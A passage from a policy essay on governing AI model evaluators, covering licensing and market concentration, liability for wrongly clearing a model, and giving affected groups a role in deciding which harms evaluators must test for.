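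But most of what makes an evaluation accountable does not depend on a particular test. A law can require evaluators to fix their methods in advance, keep raw outputs, disclose their ties and publish dissent, as other fields already do. It can leave the choice of tests to a regulator that must review them every year. Rumman Chowdhury similarly suggested to Fathom specifying what an assessment should accomplish instead of prescribing an exact test. If lawmakers waited for methods to mature, companies would keep using the same immature methods to justify releasing models, with less outside scrutiny.

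Another objection comes from people who want stricter control. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluators reverse the proper burden of proof, because companies may continue until somebody shows that a model is dangerous. It points out that the British government's own institute says its tests are not comprehensive assessments of safety. The argument is strong against the Accord and FRONTIER but much weaker against MONITOR, which requires developers to get approval first. The remaining disagreement is about what a developer could ever prove. If no existing test can establish that an advanced model is safe, strictly requiring developers to prove safety amounts to a ban. Some critics would welcome that, but legislators should decide it openly rather than leave it to test designers.

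Licensing could also entrench the few evaluators that already exist. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 of the reports that developers publish with their models. The developers ran 68% of them internally. Outside organisations took part in the other 166 or so, roughly two per report, and the same organisations appear repeatedly. They get their money from a small set of recurring funders, which sometimes includes the developers whose models they help to evaluate. The study covers only what the parties disclosed, so it may miss some evaluators and funders.

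Credit ratings are a discouraging precedent for licensing AI evaluators. American regulators wrote the ratings of a few approved agencies into financial rules, which guaranteed those agencies business. The companies selling securities paid for the ratings. Before the crash of 2008, the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. A licence for AI evaluators would carry the same danger if it required insurance and secure offices that only large firms could afford.

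A regulator can limit this by publishing its criteria, issuing provisional licences for narrow specialisms, and paying for secure facilities that small evaluators can share. The market is already concentrated without licensing, and evaluators enter it through reputation and personal contacts. A fair licence could therefore open the field to organisations that have no contacts at leading developers.

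### When an evaluator is wrong

An evaluator can by mistake clear a model that later causes harm, or raise a false alarm that costs the developer sales. Fathom says that who pays when a cleared model causes harm is almost entirely unresolved, and that this uncertainty discourages new evaluators and leaves insurers with little guidance.

Unlimited liability would make evaluators less candid. In a hypothetical case, an evaluator earns $500,000 for assessing a model that it believes has a 2% chance of causing $500 million in damage. If the evaluator had to pay for all the harm caused by models it cleared, clearing this one would have an expected cost of $10 million. It would turn the job down or word its report too vaguely for any court to call it a clearance. Because it would face no penalty for false alarms, it would also have a reason to fail almost every model, and readers would soon stop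 taking its warnings seriously.

Suppose evaluators are liable only for carelessness and that, when harm occurs, a court would wrongly find a careful evaluator negligent one time in 100. The expected cost of clearing the model then falls to $100,000, which the fee can cover and an insurer could price. Courts have worried about excessive liability for accountants since 1931, when the American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". American law later made auditors liable to investors for false statements in a company's share offering, but gave a defence to those who had investigated reasonably.

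To apply this to AI, a court would need a published standard of care, so liability and standards have to develop together. Evaluators also need protection from developers that sue over harsh findings. Chowdhury considers legal protection for independent evaluators one of the most useful things a law could provide. It should protect evaluators that report honest findings reached by a documented method, but not those that invent results or hide a conflict of interest.

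A certificate should not protect the developer to the same degree. Under SB 813 as introduced, a certificate would have helped the developer in court, even though the developer knows far more about its model than the verifier does. A developer that could transfer part of its legal risk to a small nonprofit would have less reason to look for problems the nonprofit had missed.

### Who has a say

The parties to these arrangements are mostly companies, evaluators and governments. People who live with the results, such as patients whose hospital uses a model or speakers of a language in which nobody has tested it, have much less influence. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a poorly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that affect people most. For example, a licensed, insured evaluator may do an excellent job of testing for biological weapons risks without ever checking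 whether a model misleads people applying for benefits.

Taking part in an evaluation is also different from controlling it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes design authority, which means deciding what to test and how to score it, from infrastructure authority, which means controlling the computing power, data, funding and model access the test needs. An organisation may have one without the other.

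| | Others control the infrastructure | The evaluator controls at least part of the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| **Others control most of the design** | Extractive collaboration: it contributes data or tasks to other people's work | Execution without design: it runs tests that others designed |
| **The evaluator leads the design** | Dependent innovation: it plans tests that it cannot run or sustain alone | Constrained independence: it plans and runs tests, but with limited resources |

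The researchers applied this to 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, selected from more than 200 candidate sources. African participants often supplied data, tasks and knowledge of languages, while institutions elsewhere kept control of the computing and the rules. Projects that led the design but did not control infrastructure achieved partial independence at most.

They then examined three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes to see whether the pattern was specific to poorer regions. The institutes that led each test also ran the models, even though most of the ten members are from rich countries. Kenya, the only African member, moved from labelling data to designing tasks. In a 2025 test of AI agents, its staff built tasks on fraud and impersonation and translated material into Kiswahili, but no record shows them running a model.

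A defender of the joint tests could reply that this is a sensible division of labour, because having one laboratory run every model keeps the settings the same and makes the results easier to compare. Adan and colleagues accept that the records don't show whether Kenya could have repeated the test alone. Their sample is small, and they generously count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control because the donor can't withdraw it during the funded period, although a donor who may not renew it still has influence. Even so, their main point holds, because Kenya could help set the scoring rules, have the right to publish a different interpretation and be able to order a rerun even if testing stayed central. They conclude that access has to come with control over priorities, methods, publication and continuity.

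Branford and Kraft give the complaint a philosophical basis. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who described five "faces of oppression", and argue that benchmarking shows four of them (they leave out violence). The four are exploitation, in which one group benefits from another's labour; marginalisation, or exclusion from useful participation; powerlessness, or a lack of authority over one's own work; and cultural imperialism, which treats a dominant group's experience as the norm.

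Two of their examples are the poorly paid workers who write and label test items, and question sets that overrepresent men and Western places. A developer that tunes its model to such a set gets a better score but may make its product worse for everyone else. The prestige, citations and trust that high scores bring go increasingly to the laboratories that can afford to compete. Following Young, they call this a structural injustice, because it can result from ordinary choices that each person involved could defend.

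"Oppression" is a strong word for losing a place on a leaderboard, and benchmarks can also help outsiders. An unknown laboratory that does well on a public test gets attention it could not have bought. Branford and Kraft also go too far when they say that many prominent benchmarks only mislead the public about human-like machines and shut people out of the debate. Models have solved some of the open problems in FrontierMath Erdős, and a valid proof of a previously unproved theorem is evidence of ability, whatever the faults of other tests. Branford and Kraft describe OpenAI's arrangement over FrontierMath as invalidating the very idea of evaluation, yet GPT-5 Pro did no better on the Tier 4 problems OpenAI could see than on those it could not.

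The structural argument is still useful for deciding what to change. If an injustice comes from normal practice, neither punishing a dishonest developer nor having a more independent auditor run the same Western question set will remove it. Removing it requires changing who chooses the questions. Young's concept of domination, the exclusion of people from decisions that affect them, describes the problem of governing evaluators more directly than oppression does, though Branford and Kraft leave it aside.

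A licensing body could give affected groups some of this power by reserving seats for patients, workers and consumer organisations on the committee that decides which harms evaluators must test for. It could pay these members for their time, since companies will send full-time staff. It could also let such groups petition for an evaluation of a model already in use, and require a reasoned answer to each petition. Representatives may lack technical knowledge, and some will speak for their organisation more than for the people it claims to represent. But they would not need to set the model's temperature or write the scoring code. A committee of benefit claimants can say that a wrong answer about eligibility is a serious failure, and evaluators can then work out how to measure its frequency.
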